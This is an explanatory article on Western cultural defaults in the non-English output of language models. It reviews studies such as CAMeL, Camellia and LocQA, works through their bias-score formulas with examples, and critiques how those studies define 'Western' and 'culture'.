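# Western cultural bias in the non-English output of multilingual and regional language models

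## What the bias is, and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write in dozens of languages, and in many of them they tend to fill in details from Western life. A user who asks in Arabic, Hindi or Indonesian for a name, a dish or a legal rule often gets one from the United States or Western Europe. Researchers usually call this Western bias or cultural bias. A more exact term is Western default, meaning a model's tendency to supply Western content when nothing in the request calls for it, or when the context calls for local content.

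The best-known example comes from *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a Georgia Institute of Technology study in which models completed Arabic sentences. One sentence, reproduced in the conference slides (Naous and colleagues, 2024), translates as "After Maghrib prayer I'm going with friends to drink …". Maghrib is the Muslim prayer at sunset. Suggestions from GPT-4 and from Jais, a model built for Arabic, included wine, whisky and tequila. In the West, "going for a drink" commonly means alcohol, but in the Arab world it often means coffee or tea, and this speaker has just finished praying. Coffee, mocha and hibiscus also came up, so the models could produce suitable answers. Georgia Tech's *LLMs Generate Western Bias Even When Trained with Non-Western Languages* (2024) reports that other requests in Arabic also produced Western answers, such as ravioli for a dish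 and Roseanne for an Arab woman's name.

Users may find such answers upsetting, and an answer that assumes the wrong country's tax deadline or emergency number can do practical harm. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 90 papers, cites evidence that people mistrust conversational systems that lack cultural awareness and eventually stop using them. The bias can also affect what people write themselves. In *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), 115 Indian participants were given AI writing suggestions for short essays, and the suggestions introduced Westernized or exoticized prose.

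### From training text to the next word

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for everything that could come next. The candidates are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, set out the steps. The model turns each token of the text into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists one layer at a time, and each layer can bring in information from earlier tokens, which is how "prayer" can affect what follows "drink". From the last token's final list the model computes a score for every item in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If s(v) is the score of token v, then

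P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponentials make each probability positive, and the division makes them add up to one. A token whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. The same sentence can end with "coffee" on one run and "whisky" on the next. A Western default means that the probabilities favor Western words, so a single odd answer is weak evidence of one.

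The scores depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set through training. The first and largest stage is pretraining, which CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* describes as the process by which models learn to predict the next word. Developers run the model over a corpus, a huge collection of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way because both help with prediction, and it also picks up the habits of the corpus. If friends who go out to drink mostly drink wine in the training text, wine will score well, and nothing in the procedure checks whether wine suits the user.

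Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, called an instruction-tuned model. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a study of the data used in each step, covers three steps of post-training: examples of instructions with good responses, then comparisons that show which answers people prefer, and then reasoning data, the most recent addition. Where developers publish both the base model and the instruction-tuned model, researchers can ask each the same questions and see whether a bias was already there after pretraining or grew afterwards.

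### Global and regional models

Global models, such as GPT, Llama and Gemma, are built for users everywhere, usually on text in many languages, with English making up the largest share. Regional models are built for the speakers of one country, region or language. Jais is for Arabic speakers, Nanda for Hindi speakers, and Sarvam-M for users of Indian languages. The developers of regional models often promise more than good grammar. Nanda's developers, for example, want to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era" (quoted by Agarwal and colleagues).

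The word "regional" covers two ways of building a model. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 80 models, separates regional models pretrained from scratch, such as Jais-2 from the United Arab Emirates, from global models given further training on local text, such as Bielik for Polish, Meltemi for Greek and AceGPT-v2 for Arabic. An adapted model starts with its parent's defaults. Models built from scratch are not always trained only on local text, since the original Jais learned from both Arabic and English. How well regional models do has to be tested, and the results for Indian ones have been disappointing.

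### Fluency, knowledge and default

Researchers in this field often confuse three properties of a model. Fluency is the ability to write correct, natural text in a language. Knowledge of a culture is the ability to answer correctly when a question names that culture. The default is the culture the model's answer reflects when the question doesn't specify one.

Suppose a teacher in Yogyakarta asks a model, in Indonesian, for a short reading passage about a family at breakfast. The model writes one in faultless Indonesian, in which Emma and her brother Jack pour maple syrup on their pancakes before the yellow school bus arrives. When the teacher then asks what children in Java usually eat in the morning, the model lists *nasi uduk* (rice cooked in coconut milk) and *bubur ayam* (rice porridge with chicken). The model is fluent in Indonesian and knows about local breakfasts, but its default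 is still Western. A grammar test or a quiz on Indonesian food would not detect that default.

When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered green when the question mentioned Japan. To measure the effect more widely, they gave seven models questions with two possible answers, often an American name or city and a local one. They compared accuracy on an English question that began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on the same question in Turkish without the statement. The difference, which they call the explicit–implicit localization gap, was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 points for Aya-8b, a small multilingual model, in Bengali.

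That comparison changes both the language and the hint about the country, so some of the 68 points could come from a poor grasp of Bengali. A further test makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single culture-specific word, such as a local dish or currency, in front of the question, the gap shrank dramatically in every language and model. One extra word does not teach a model to read Bengali, so it more plausibly steers the model toward information it already contains.

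Weak fluency in a language can also hide what a model knows about the culture. Zhang and colleagues asked models questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions were about local culture, mostly from regional exams and benchmarks, and others needed no local knowledge. They then estimated each model's ability on a common scale that accounts for question difficulty. For Telugu and Nepali, models did worse in the local language than in English by 1.22 points on the culture-free questions, but by only 0.27 on the local ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 0.95-point difference as an advantage in reaching local knowledge through the local language. They found such an advantage in 98 percent of the model-language combinations they report. This interpretation assumes that poor command of Telugu, for example, lowers a model's scores about equally on both sets of questions. Still,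 the result is a good reason not to assume that a model with a low score in a local language is ignorant of the culture.

It doesn't show what models assume by default, though, because each cultural question in that study began by naming the country. Most cultural tests do something similar. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a question names the place, the model doesn't have to assume one. The paper distinguishes a model's capabilities, what it can answer, from its propensities, what it assumes. Its test leaves the country out, and almost all of the 32 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, leaned toward American answers in languages other than English.

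Even then, defaults are hard to observe. If a model answers a question in Indonesian by giving 21 as the legal drinking age, it may have fallen back on American law, or it may just as well have given the Indonesian answer, which is also 21. Distinguishing the two requires looking for a pattern across many questions.

How bad a Western answer is depends on the prompt. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines the bias to cover both prompts that leave the culture open and prompts that specify a non-Western one. The sentence about evening prayer is a culturally grounded prompt, meaning that it signals a culture, and tequila is a mistake there. A neutral prompt signals no culture, so an Arabic sentence about a terrible meal could end in lasagne without any error. Naous and colleagues concede that the right default for neutral prompts depends on the user,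 since an Arabic speaker living outside the Arab world may want a model to follow the local culture. Neutral prompts can still reveal a persistent lean toward Western answers. Whether the language itself should count as a signal is harder to settle in general, because Indonesian points fairly clearly to Indonesia but French is an official language in 29 countries.

### What researchers count as "Western" and as "culture"

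In most of this work, "Western" means Western Europe and North America, but the boundary varies, even within a single project. Naous and colleagues collected places, authors and sports clubs from Western Europe and North America, but the students who sorted their other material were told to count European and North American countries as Western. Of the Western places they took from the database Wikidata, about 9,500 were North American and 1,500 European. Other researchers narrow the term to one country. Agarwal and colleagues use the United States to represent the West, and Mor-Lan and colleagues measure only bias toward American answers.

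That is often a sensible choice, because much of what looks Western is American. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models write American English when a prompt asks for English, and that asking for British English changes the output but does not reliably remove the American forms. English speakers outside the United States therefore face a similar problem. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the contrast between the West and a non-Western culture sociologically problematic, since the West is as varied in its groups and practices as anywhere else, but they accept it as a practical way to show that models represent some people poorly. The contrast is less useful for describing where an answer comes from, since a score for "Western" bias alone cannot distinguish a French default from an American one.

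"Culture" is even vaguer. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) offers a typical working definition of it as the way of life that a group shares, including material things such as names, foods and clothing as well as beliefs, values and customs. Researchers can't test a model against a whole way of life, so they test something countable instead. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no explicit definition of culture in any of the papers they surveyed, which instead defined it implicitly through their choice of data.

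Naous and colleagues test models on cultural entities, which are named things associated with a culture. They use eight types, ranging from personal names and drinks to places of worship. Mor-Lan and colleagues test facts that differ between countries, such as laws and dates. Testing norms requires a short scene. In one that Agarwal and colleagues use, a dinner guest starts to eat with her left hand, and the model must judge whether this was acceptable in India. To test values, researchers compare a model's answers to international polls, such as the World Values Survey, with those of people in each country. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so calling it "culturally biased" means little unless we know which was used.

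Each stand-in misses a lot. Entity lists work poorly for things that have spread between cultures. Naous and colleagues count traditional garments such as the *jellabiya* as Arab clothing and the hoodie as Western. Plenty of teenagers in Cairo wear hoodies, so a model can describe one of them accurately and still raise its Western score. The lists also treat the Arab world as one place, although a dish can be everyday food in the Gulf and unfamiliar in Morocco. Naous and colleagues acknowledge this second limit and leave finer divisions to later work.

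Countries are also poor proxies for culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 tests, one of which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Several others count the majority's answer as correct and so treat disagreement within a society as noise. The people who build such tests often know this. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations sections of 57 papers, and in about 37 percent of the papers the researchers admit that their stand-in for culture was too narrow or too coarse.

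Anthropologists distinguish thin description, which records from outside what a group does, from thick description, which includes the group's own account of why they do it and what it means to them. Nearly everything that researchers can count across thousands of model outputs is thin. For example, checking names and dishes would not reveal a problem in a model's Indonesian story where every character has the right name and breakfast, but the eldest daughter moves out at eighteen to find herself and no one in the family objects.

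## Arab and Western names, foods and places in Arabic text

Naous and colleagues built CAMeL (Cultural Appropriateness Measure Set for LMs) to measure how often a model leans toward the West, which a few odd completions, like tequila after evening prayer, can't show. It consists of 20,368 Arab and Western entities written in Arabic and 628 Arabic sentences, each with a gap where an entity belongs. Researchers have since extended the design to nine other languages, so its weaknesses matter beyond Arabic.

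### The entities and the sentences

The entities belong to eight types: personal names, dishes, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. Most came from Wikidata, which lists a country or nationality for cities, authors and clubs, so those were easy to sort. Its Arabic coverage of some other types was poor. For example, it had 353 Arab women's names but only one Western one. The team therefore searched the Arabic part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases that tend to come right before an entity, such as "sister named", which is usually followed by a woman's name. They avoided using language models at this stage because they were going to test language models with the entities. The search produced 5,000 to 10,000 candidates per type, and two students who are native Arabic speakers sorted them by hand. The students agreed closely, with a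 Cohen's kappa of 0.927, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The lists are very uneven. Cities make up 12,497 of the 20,368 entities, and 11,436 of those cities are Western. There are only 142 drinks and 119 garments. Some of the sorting is also crude. All mosques count as Arab and all churches as Western, although millions of Arabic speakers in Egypt, Lebanon and elsewhere are Christians.

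Naous and colleagues took their sentences from Twitter/X because they wanted text that people had actually written. They searched for Arab entities from their lists and for phrases such as "by the Arab author", and kept tweets in which only an Arab entity would make sense. About 15 percent were suitable. They replaced the original entity with a gap to create 250 culturally grounded prompts, about two-thirds of them in dialect and the rest in Modern Standard Arabic. One reads, in translation, "What the world spoils my Arab cooking skills will fix, today I made …". Another recalls night prayers during Ramadan, with a gap in place of the mosque's name. The tweets date from August and September 2023, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

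Another 378 prompts are neutral. The team found them by searching for everyday phrases such as "I ate" or "I visited the city of".

Many of the grounded prompts contain the word "Arab", partly because the team searched for it. In one, Ronaldo looks like an Arab wearing the …. Arabic speakers don't usually label their own cooking or friends as Arab, so these cues are more explicit than those in most conversations, which makes the test easier.

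### The Cultural Bias Score

To score a model, Naous and colleagues compare the probabilities it gives to Arab and Western entities in the same gap. Take a sentence t, a list of N Arab entities a₁ to a_N, and a list of M Western entities of the same type, b₁ to b_M. The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) for that sentence is

CBS(t) = 100 × (1 / (N × M)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)]

Here P(bⱼ | t) is the probability that bⱼ fills the gap in t. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The double sum counts the pairs in which the Western entity is more likely than the Arab one, and the rest of the formula turns that count into a percentage. The model's score for a type of entity, such as food, is the average over all the sentences for that type. A score of 0 means that every Arab entity is more likely than every Western one, and 100 means the reverse.

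For the sentence about Arab cooking, the Arab list contains kabsa (spiced rice with meat) and mansaf (lamb in a yoghurt sauce), and the Western list contains lasagne, ravioli and meatloaf. The table gives invented probabilities for two imaginary models.

| Dish | List | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabsa | Arab | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| Mansaf | Arab | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Lasagne | Western | 0.010 | 0.600 |
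| Ravioli | Western | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Meatloaf | Western | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Two Arab and three Western dishes make six pairs. Model A ranks kabsa above all three Western dishes, and mansaf above meatloaf but below lasagne and ravioli. The Western dish ranks higher in two of the six pairs, so the CBS is 33.3 percent. Model B ranks lasagne above both Arab dishes, and ravioli and meatloaf below both, so its CBS is also 33.3 percent.

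Yet Model A would write kabsa 60 percent of the time, and Model B would write lasagne just as often. The score depends only on which member of each pair is more likely, not by how much, and a dish that the model would almost never write counts as much as its most likely dish. A CBS of 33 percent therefore doesn't mean that a third of the model's answers are Western.

Models split many words into several tokens, and Naous and colleagues score these words by averaging the token probabilities. This can favor whichever list has more words with predictable endings, for reasons unrelated to culture. Suppose the name of a dish has three tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, because the rest is almost certain once the unlikely first token appears. The probability of the whole name is the product, about 0.0008, but the average is 0.6. A one-token name with a probability of 0.05 is about 60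 times as likely to appear, yet it scores lower. Averaging logarithms, a common alternative, gives the longer name 0.09, which is still higher than 0.05.

### What the models scored

Naous and colleagues tested 16 models, several of them in more than one size or variant. Some, such as AraBERT, follow the design of Google's BERT and fill a gap using the words on both sides. Others, such as Jais and GPT-3.5, are generative models, which continue a text from the preceding words. GPT-4 took part in other tests but has no CBS, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate it. The remaining models and their variants gave 22 sets of scores, each based on repeated random samples of 50 entities per type. The table shows some of the averages.

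| Model | Training languages | CBS, grounded prompts | CBS, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 (large) | Arabic | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| ARBERT | Arabic | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| mBERT | Many | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Jais | Arabic and English | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| XLM-R (large) | Many | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| AceGPT | Llama 2 with further Arabic training | 60.4% | 59.0% |
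| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| BLOOM | Many | 63.5% | 61.7% |

A model that used the context correctly would score close to 0 on the grounded prompts, but the averages ran from 45.5 to 63.5 percent. The neutral prompts gave nearly the same range, and only one of the 22 sets of scores differed by more than three points between the two kinds of prompt. BLOOM, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT scored slightly higher when the context was Arab. The two kinds of prompt use different sentences, so a gap of a point or two means little, but good use of the word "Arab" would have lowered a model's score by tens of points.

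Naous and colleagues conclude that the models have a noticeable preference for Western entities. I̶n̶ most cases the numbers support a weaker claim better.

A model that ranked the entities at random would score 50 percent, and 15 of the 22 averages are within five points of that. These 15 show that the models failed to use the context, but not that they actively favored the West. There is better evidence of that in BLOOM, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT, which all scored 60 percent or above.

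An average near 50 can also result from strong leanings that cancel out. ARBERT scored 32 percent on men's names and 65 percent on places of worship. The larger XLM-R ranked the church above the mosque in 84 percent of pairs, far more than an indifferent model would, even though the sentences were about subjects such as Ramadan prayers. But it scored 88 percent on the neutral prompts, so it seems to have ranked churches above mosques largely regardless of the sentence. Such a fixed ranking could come from how common the words are or how the model's vocabulary splits them.

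Clothing also has an outsized effect on the averages. CAMeL scores men's and women's clothing separately because Arabic grammar marks gender. Together, the two categories make up a fifth of each model's average, although they are based on just 119 words and on the doubtful rule that a hoodie is Western. Leaving out clothing lowers the smaller AraBERT's average from 49 to 45 percent but hardly changes BLOOM's.

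It isn't clear what a good score would be on the neutral prompts. Arabic speakers tweeting about lunch presumably mention Arab dishes more than half the time, so a model at 50 percent would still mention Western dishes more often than its users do. The size of that difference is unknown without a score for human writers.

Naous and colleagues were most surprised that models trained only on Arabic also scored high. Their published figures average about 51 percent for the Arabic-only models and 55 percent for the multilingual ones. The two groups overlap considerably, and CAMeLBERT, which was trained only on Arabic, scored higher than mBERT. They suspect that Arabic training text contains a lot of Western content, and a separate experiment on Arabic corpora supports this. They also examined the lists of numbers that models use to represent each entity. Most of the Arabic-only models kept Arab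 and Western entities in separate clusters, while XLM-R mixed them. On their numerical measure of this separation, however, the other multilingual models fell within the range of the Arabic-only ones, so the contrast comes mainly from XLM-R.

Generative models were also at a disadvantage because they received only the words before the gap. Arabic adjectives follow their nouns, so in a tweet about supporting "the Arab club …" the word for "Arab" can come after the club's name, where a generative model doesn't receive it. Naous and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some of the prompts to put the Arab reference first, but any other clues later in the sentence were still lost. Comparing the two kinds of model is therefore risky, and the three highest scores all belong to generative models. Among the BERT-type models alone, the gap between Arabic-only and multilingual models shrinks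 to about two points. The missing words can't explain the main result, though, because the BERT-type models had the whole sentence and still scored between 46 and 58 percent.

### Stories, name recognition and sentiment

Naous and colleagues also tested how models treat Arab names supplied in the prompt. They asked several generative models, in Arabic, for a story about a character with each name on their lists, then used an odds ratio to compare the adjectives in stories about Arab-named and Western-named characters. For example, if "poor" accounts for 20 of every 1,000 adjectives in the Arab stories and 5 of every 1,000 in the Western ones, the odds are 20/980 and 5/995. Dividing the Western odds by the Arab odds gives about 0.25. A ratio below 1 means the adjective is more typical of the Arab stories.

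Across models, "poor" was more typical of the Arab stories, and "wealthy" was more typical of stories about men with Western names. Adjectives about tradition were also more typical of Arab characters, while Western characters were more often described as likeable or of high status. When the researchers read the stories, they repeatedly found Arab characters "born into a poor and modest family". They had picked the adjectives that revealed stereotypes from those with the 50 highest and 50 lowest ratios, so the results show that the stereotypes exist but not what share of stories contain them. *Culture-Gen*, an earlier study summarized in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, similarly found that models often attached "traditional" to non-Western cultures and rarely to Western countries.

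This fault differs from the one CBS measures. A model that makes Arab characters poor more often must have linked their names to the Arab world, so the problem is what it associates with Arab culture, not a failure to notice that culture.

Other tests concern software that reads Arabic text. Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names of people and places in a passage, and researchers grade it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked items that are correct) and recall (the share of real items that the system found):

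F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Naous and colleagues tested how well models find the names of people and places in Arabic text. They filled the gaps in their grounded prompts with random Arab entities, then with random Western ones, and compared the F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of marked words that are correct) and recall (the share of names found) into a score out of 100. Most models did better on the Western entities, by around 5 points for personal names and up to 20 for places, even though the sentences suited Arab entities. This may be partly because many Arabic names are also ordinary words.

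Naous and colleagues used the same method to test sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one city or dish for another shouldn't change the label, but nearly all the models wrongly labeled sentences as negative more often when they contained Arab entities. The wrong positive labels showed no clear pattern, and overall accuracy, measured by F1, hardly differed between the Arab and Western sets. The BERT-type models had learned the task from Arabic hotel reviews, so some of the negative associations could come from the reviews rather than pretraining. Naous and colleagues acknowledge that this later training may have made the unfairness worse.

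### Later tests in Arabic and Asian languages

None of these models is newer than early 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models had not solved the problem in Arabic by early 2025. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), which uses an updated version of CAMeL, reports that models adapt to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic. More recent Arabic research has turned from entities to behavior and norms. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues had native speakers rate the advice and opinions of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1.

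*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to CAMeL, covers nine Asian languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. It contains 19,530 entities and 2,173 sentences from social media. The researchers had to adapt the entity lists to each place, collecting cricket clubs for India and Pakistan and football clubs for East Asia. They took Korean and Chinese first names from government statistics because Wikidata's were badly out of date. They left out clothing because people in China and Japan now wear traditional dress mostly on special occasions. Some lists are very short, with only 11 Pakistani drinks and 24 Vietnamese authors.

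Camellia tested Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3. On grounded prompts, most average scores were between 30 and 40 percent, which is better than in the Arabic study but still far from the 0 to 5 percent that the researchers consider appropriate. The improvement is hard to interpret because the languages, models and scoring all differ. Camellia multiplies the probabilities of a word's pieces, while CAMeL averages them. This difference can reverse the result for a pair, as with the three-piece dish above.

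As in Arabic, scores were only slightly higher on neutral prompts than on grounded ones, so the models again made little use of the context. But scores in the thirties are well below 50, which means that in most of these languages the models favored the local entity more often than the Western one, even when nothing in the sentence called for it. This is weak evidence for a general Western default, and the results vary widely by topic. In some Japanese and Vietnamese tests, the models favored Western authors in nearly 75 percent of pairs, while in some Chinese and Urdu tests they favored Western foods in close to 5 percent.

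Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers suggest that it had more relevant training text, but they can't check because none of the developers has published the data. When the researchers translated the sentences and entities into English, the scores generally rose to between 40 and 70 percent, meaning that the models adapted to Asian cultures worse in English. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* reports the reverse for Arabic.

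The unfair treatment of Arab entities in sentiment and recognition also did not carry over consistently to other non-Western languages. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western entities, not Asian ones, with negative sentiment, and Qwen often linked Asian entities with positive sentiment. Models were usually better at picking out local entities from a paragraph. In Urdu text, Gemma found 82 percent of Pakistani entities and 61 percent of Western ones. In Vietnamese text, however, Llama found 75 percent of Vietnamese entities and 88 percent of Western ones.

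In *MAKIEval*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what models write freely rather than how they rank a list. They asked seven models for short texts in 13 languages, including Arabic, Persian, Hindi, Korean and Chinese. A typical neutral prompt requested about 50 words on a person having dinner. The researchers collected 500 answers to each prompt, used GPT-4o-mini to pick out items such as foods, books and songs, and looked up each item's country of origin in Wikidata.

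When the prompt named no country, Llama 3 often produced items from the country where the prompt's language is spoken, such as Chinese items in Chinese and Turkish items in Turkish. It also produced items from other countries, especially the United States, Italy and China. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is more complex than a general bias toward the West. Naming a country in the prompt usually increased the share of items from that country, and this worked best in English. Giving the character a typical local name helped less, which suggests that a hint has to be fairly explicit.

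A model can fit these findings and still have a high CBS. Like Model A in the table, it may nearly always write kabsa yet rank many rarer Arab dishes below lasagne. For someone who wants a story or a recipe, what the model writes matters more than the full ranking. But measuring free writing has its own problems. Wikidata gives each dish one origin, however widely it is eaten, so a Korean text about pizza counts as Italian. Zhao and colleagues also had to tell two of the models explicitly which language to use, because Qwen had answered up to 80 percent of some prompts in Chinese regardless of the prompt's language.

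Names need careful interpretation because chatbots reuse certain ones across contexts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, a 2026 study of multilingual safety training, a model filled in 108,579 names of people in prompts across about 30 languages. The most common was Elena, followed by Sofia and Clara. Elena made up under 3 percent of the total, and the model used at least 535 different names in every language, so the ranking is weak evidence of a Western default. The researchers were producing training data, not testing for cultural bias.

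Elara was also on that list, in 30 languages, and chatbots use the name often in English fiction too. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random had the same name 7.3 percent of the time, and names such as Elara and Elias were far more common than in human writing. A heroine called Elara in an Indonesian story would probably count as Western under an entity list, but an American reader might find the name as odd as an Indonesian reader would.

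## American answers to questions asked in other languages

Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA (short for Localized QA) to test which country a model assumes when a question doesn't name one. Its questions are about facts with a right answer, like Indonesia's emergency phone number, whereas people may disagree about whether Elara is a Western name.

### Questions that name no country

LocQA has 44 questions about things that differ between countries, such as the legal drinking age, the national currency, the start of the fiscal year and the shape of a stop sign. A few concern language, such as the usual format for dates. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. They then found the answers for each locale, defined as a country with at least a million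 native speakers of the language. Spanish has 20 locales, including the United States, while Japanese has only Japan. In total there are 49 locales and 2,156 answers, counting Canada, Switzerland and the United States twice because each appears under two languages.

LocQA's questions don't name a country, so they test which country a model assumes rather than its knowledge of each one. In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) named the country when they asked models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. The models did better in Western languages (the researchers count Russian as one), but they did not consistently do better on questions about Western countries. Some did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain.

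LocQA's annotators kept the questions vague on purpose. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel. An Israeli user would probably write "Knesset", so everyday questions contain clues that LocQA leaves out. Some of the questions also suggest the United States in any language, such as one about when the declaration of independence was signed. Japan doesn't have one, so someone who asks this in Japanese may well mean the American declaration, but LocQA still counts 1776 as an American answer.

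### How the score works

Mor-Lan and colleagues measure how often replies include the American answer, then subtract the rate at which that answer is also correct locally. For one language, the score is

B = (1 / Q) × Σ [u(q) − e(q)]

The sum runs over all Q questions. u(q) is 1 if the reply to question q includes the American answer and 0 otherwise. e(q) is the share of the language's locales where the American answer is also the local one. The average of u is the observed rate of American answers, and the average of e is the expected rate. The overall score is the unweighted average across the 11 languages other than English.

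The drinking age, for example, is 21 in the United States. It is 20 in Japan, so e is 0 for Japanese. It is 21 in both Indonesia and Malaysia, the two locales for Indonesian, so e is 1 for Indonesian. The table shows how some possible replies would score.

| Language of question | Reply | u | e | u − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Japanese | 20 in Japan, 21 in the United States | 1 | 0 | 1 |
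| Indonesian | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Indonesian | 18 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The subtraction prevents a correct answer of 21 in Indonesian from counting as American bias. But the wrong answer in the last row lowers the score, so a model that makes many mistakes can appear less biased toward American answers than it is. The Japanese reply that gives both ages scores the same as one that gives only 21, even though it is accurate and includes the answer a user in Japan needs.

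Lists cause a further problem in the seven of the 11 languages that have more than one locale. For example, the emergency number is 911 in Mexico, as in the United States, but 112 in Spain. Suppose 911 were correct in half of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales. A model that gave the number for one locale chosen at random would score 0 on average, but a model that listed the right number for all 20 would always include 911 and score 0.5, even though it didn't favor the United States.

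### How often models gave American answers

Mor-Lan and colleagues gave 32 models, the newest from late 2025, questions without instructions and let them answer in their own words. On average, 50 percent of the replies in languages other than English included the American answer. The expected rate was 26 percent, so the average score was 0.24. Falcon 3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, scored about 0, while xAI's Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42. Instruction-tuned models leaned further toward American answers than their base versions did.

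The American answers took several forms:

| How the American answer appeared | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beside a correct local answer | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model lists the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan |
| As the choice among several valid answers | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives only 911 |
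| In place of the local answer | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the American one |
| As a comparison | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model explains Spanish by contrast with English |

These add up to about 34 percent of replies. The other 16 percent or so that included the American answer did so because it was also the local one.

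Most of these replies are better than the average of 0.24 suggests. About half of the 34 percent also contained a correct local answer. The Korean reply is arguably the best a model can do without knowing where the user is. LocQA can't be used to tell why models so often include the United States, because it has no matching score for how often they add, say, the German or Japanese answer. The Spanish reply of 911 could come from a Mexican default as easily as from an American one. The clearest failures are the 6.5 percent of replies, about one in 15, in which an American fact replaced the local one.

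*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), which counted lists separately, found very few American answers to prompts in Chinese. The study gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, without naming a country. A bilingual annotator recorded whose rules each reply relied on. When the prompt was in Chinese, 43 to 62 percent of replies relied on Chinese rules, depending on the instructions and on whether the model was American or Chinese. Many of the others gave only general principles. Only 0 to 6 percent relied on American rules, and none of those came from GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

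That is close to LocQA's 6.5 percent for outright replacement, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Chinese may be an easy case, though, because so much has been written in it about China. And if a model assumes that questions in Chinese are about China, a Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance may get an answer that is useless there.

Differences between models in LocQA are hard to interpret because some models gave usable answers far more often than others. Mor-Lan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the replies, and in 18.2 percent of those from instruction-tuned models it found no usable answer, meaning neither a local answer nor the American one. The share ranged from 5 to 51 percent across models. Models that gave usable answers more often also had higher American scores (a correlation of 0.80). Counting only replies with a usable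 answer produced a similar but not identical order of models (a rank correlation of 0.81). Some of the gap between Falcon 3 and Grok 4 may therefore reflect how often each gave a usable answer. The automatic checking seems reliable, since people agreed with it in 92 percent of 80 sampled cases and using GPT-5-mini as the checker produced almost the same American scores.

Scores also varied by subject. Instruction-tuned models averaged 0.30 on questions about the state and the country, such as currency and emergency numbers, 0.23 on language, 0.20 on holidays and the calendar, 0.07 on leisure and culture, and 0.05 on law. The leisure and law groups have only three questions each, and two of the law questions, on jaywalking and pepper spray, are yes-or-no questions, so the American answer is often also the local one. For the language questions, the "American" answer is the English one, so a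 model that describes English word order when asked in Japanese shows a bias toward English, but not toward the United States in particular.

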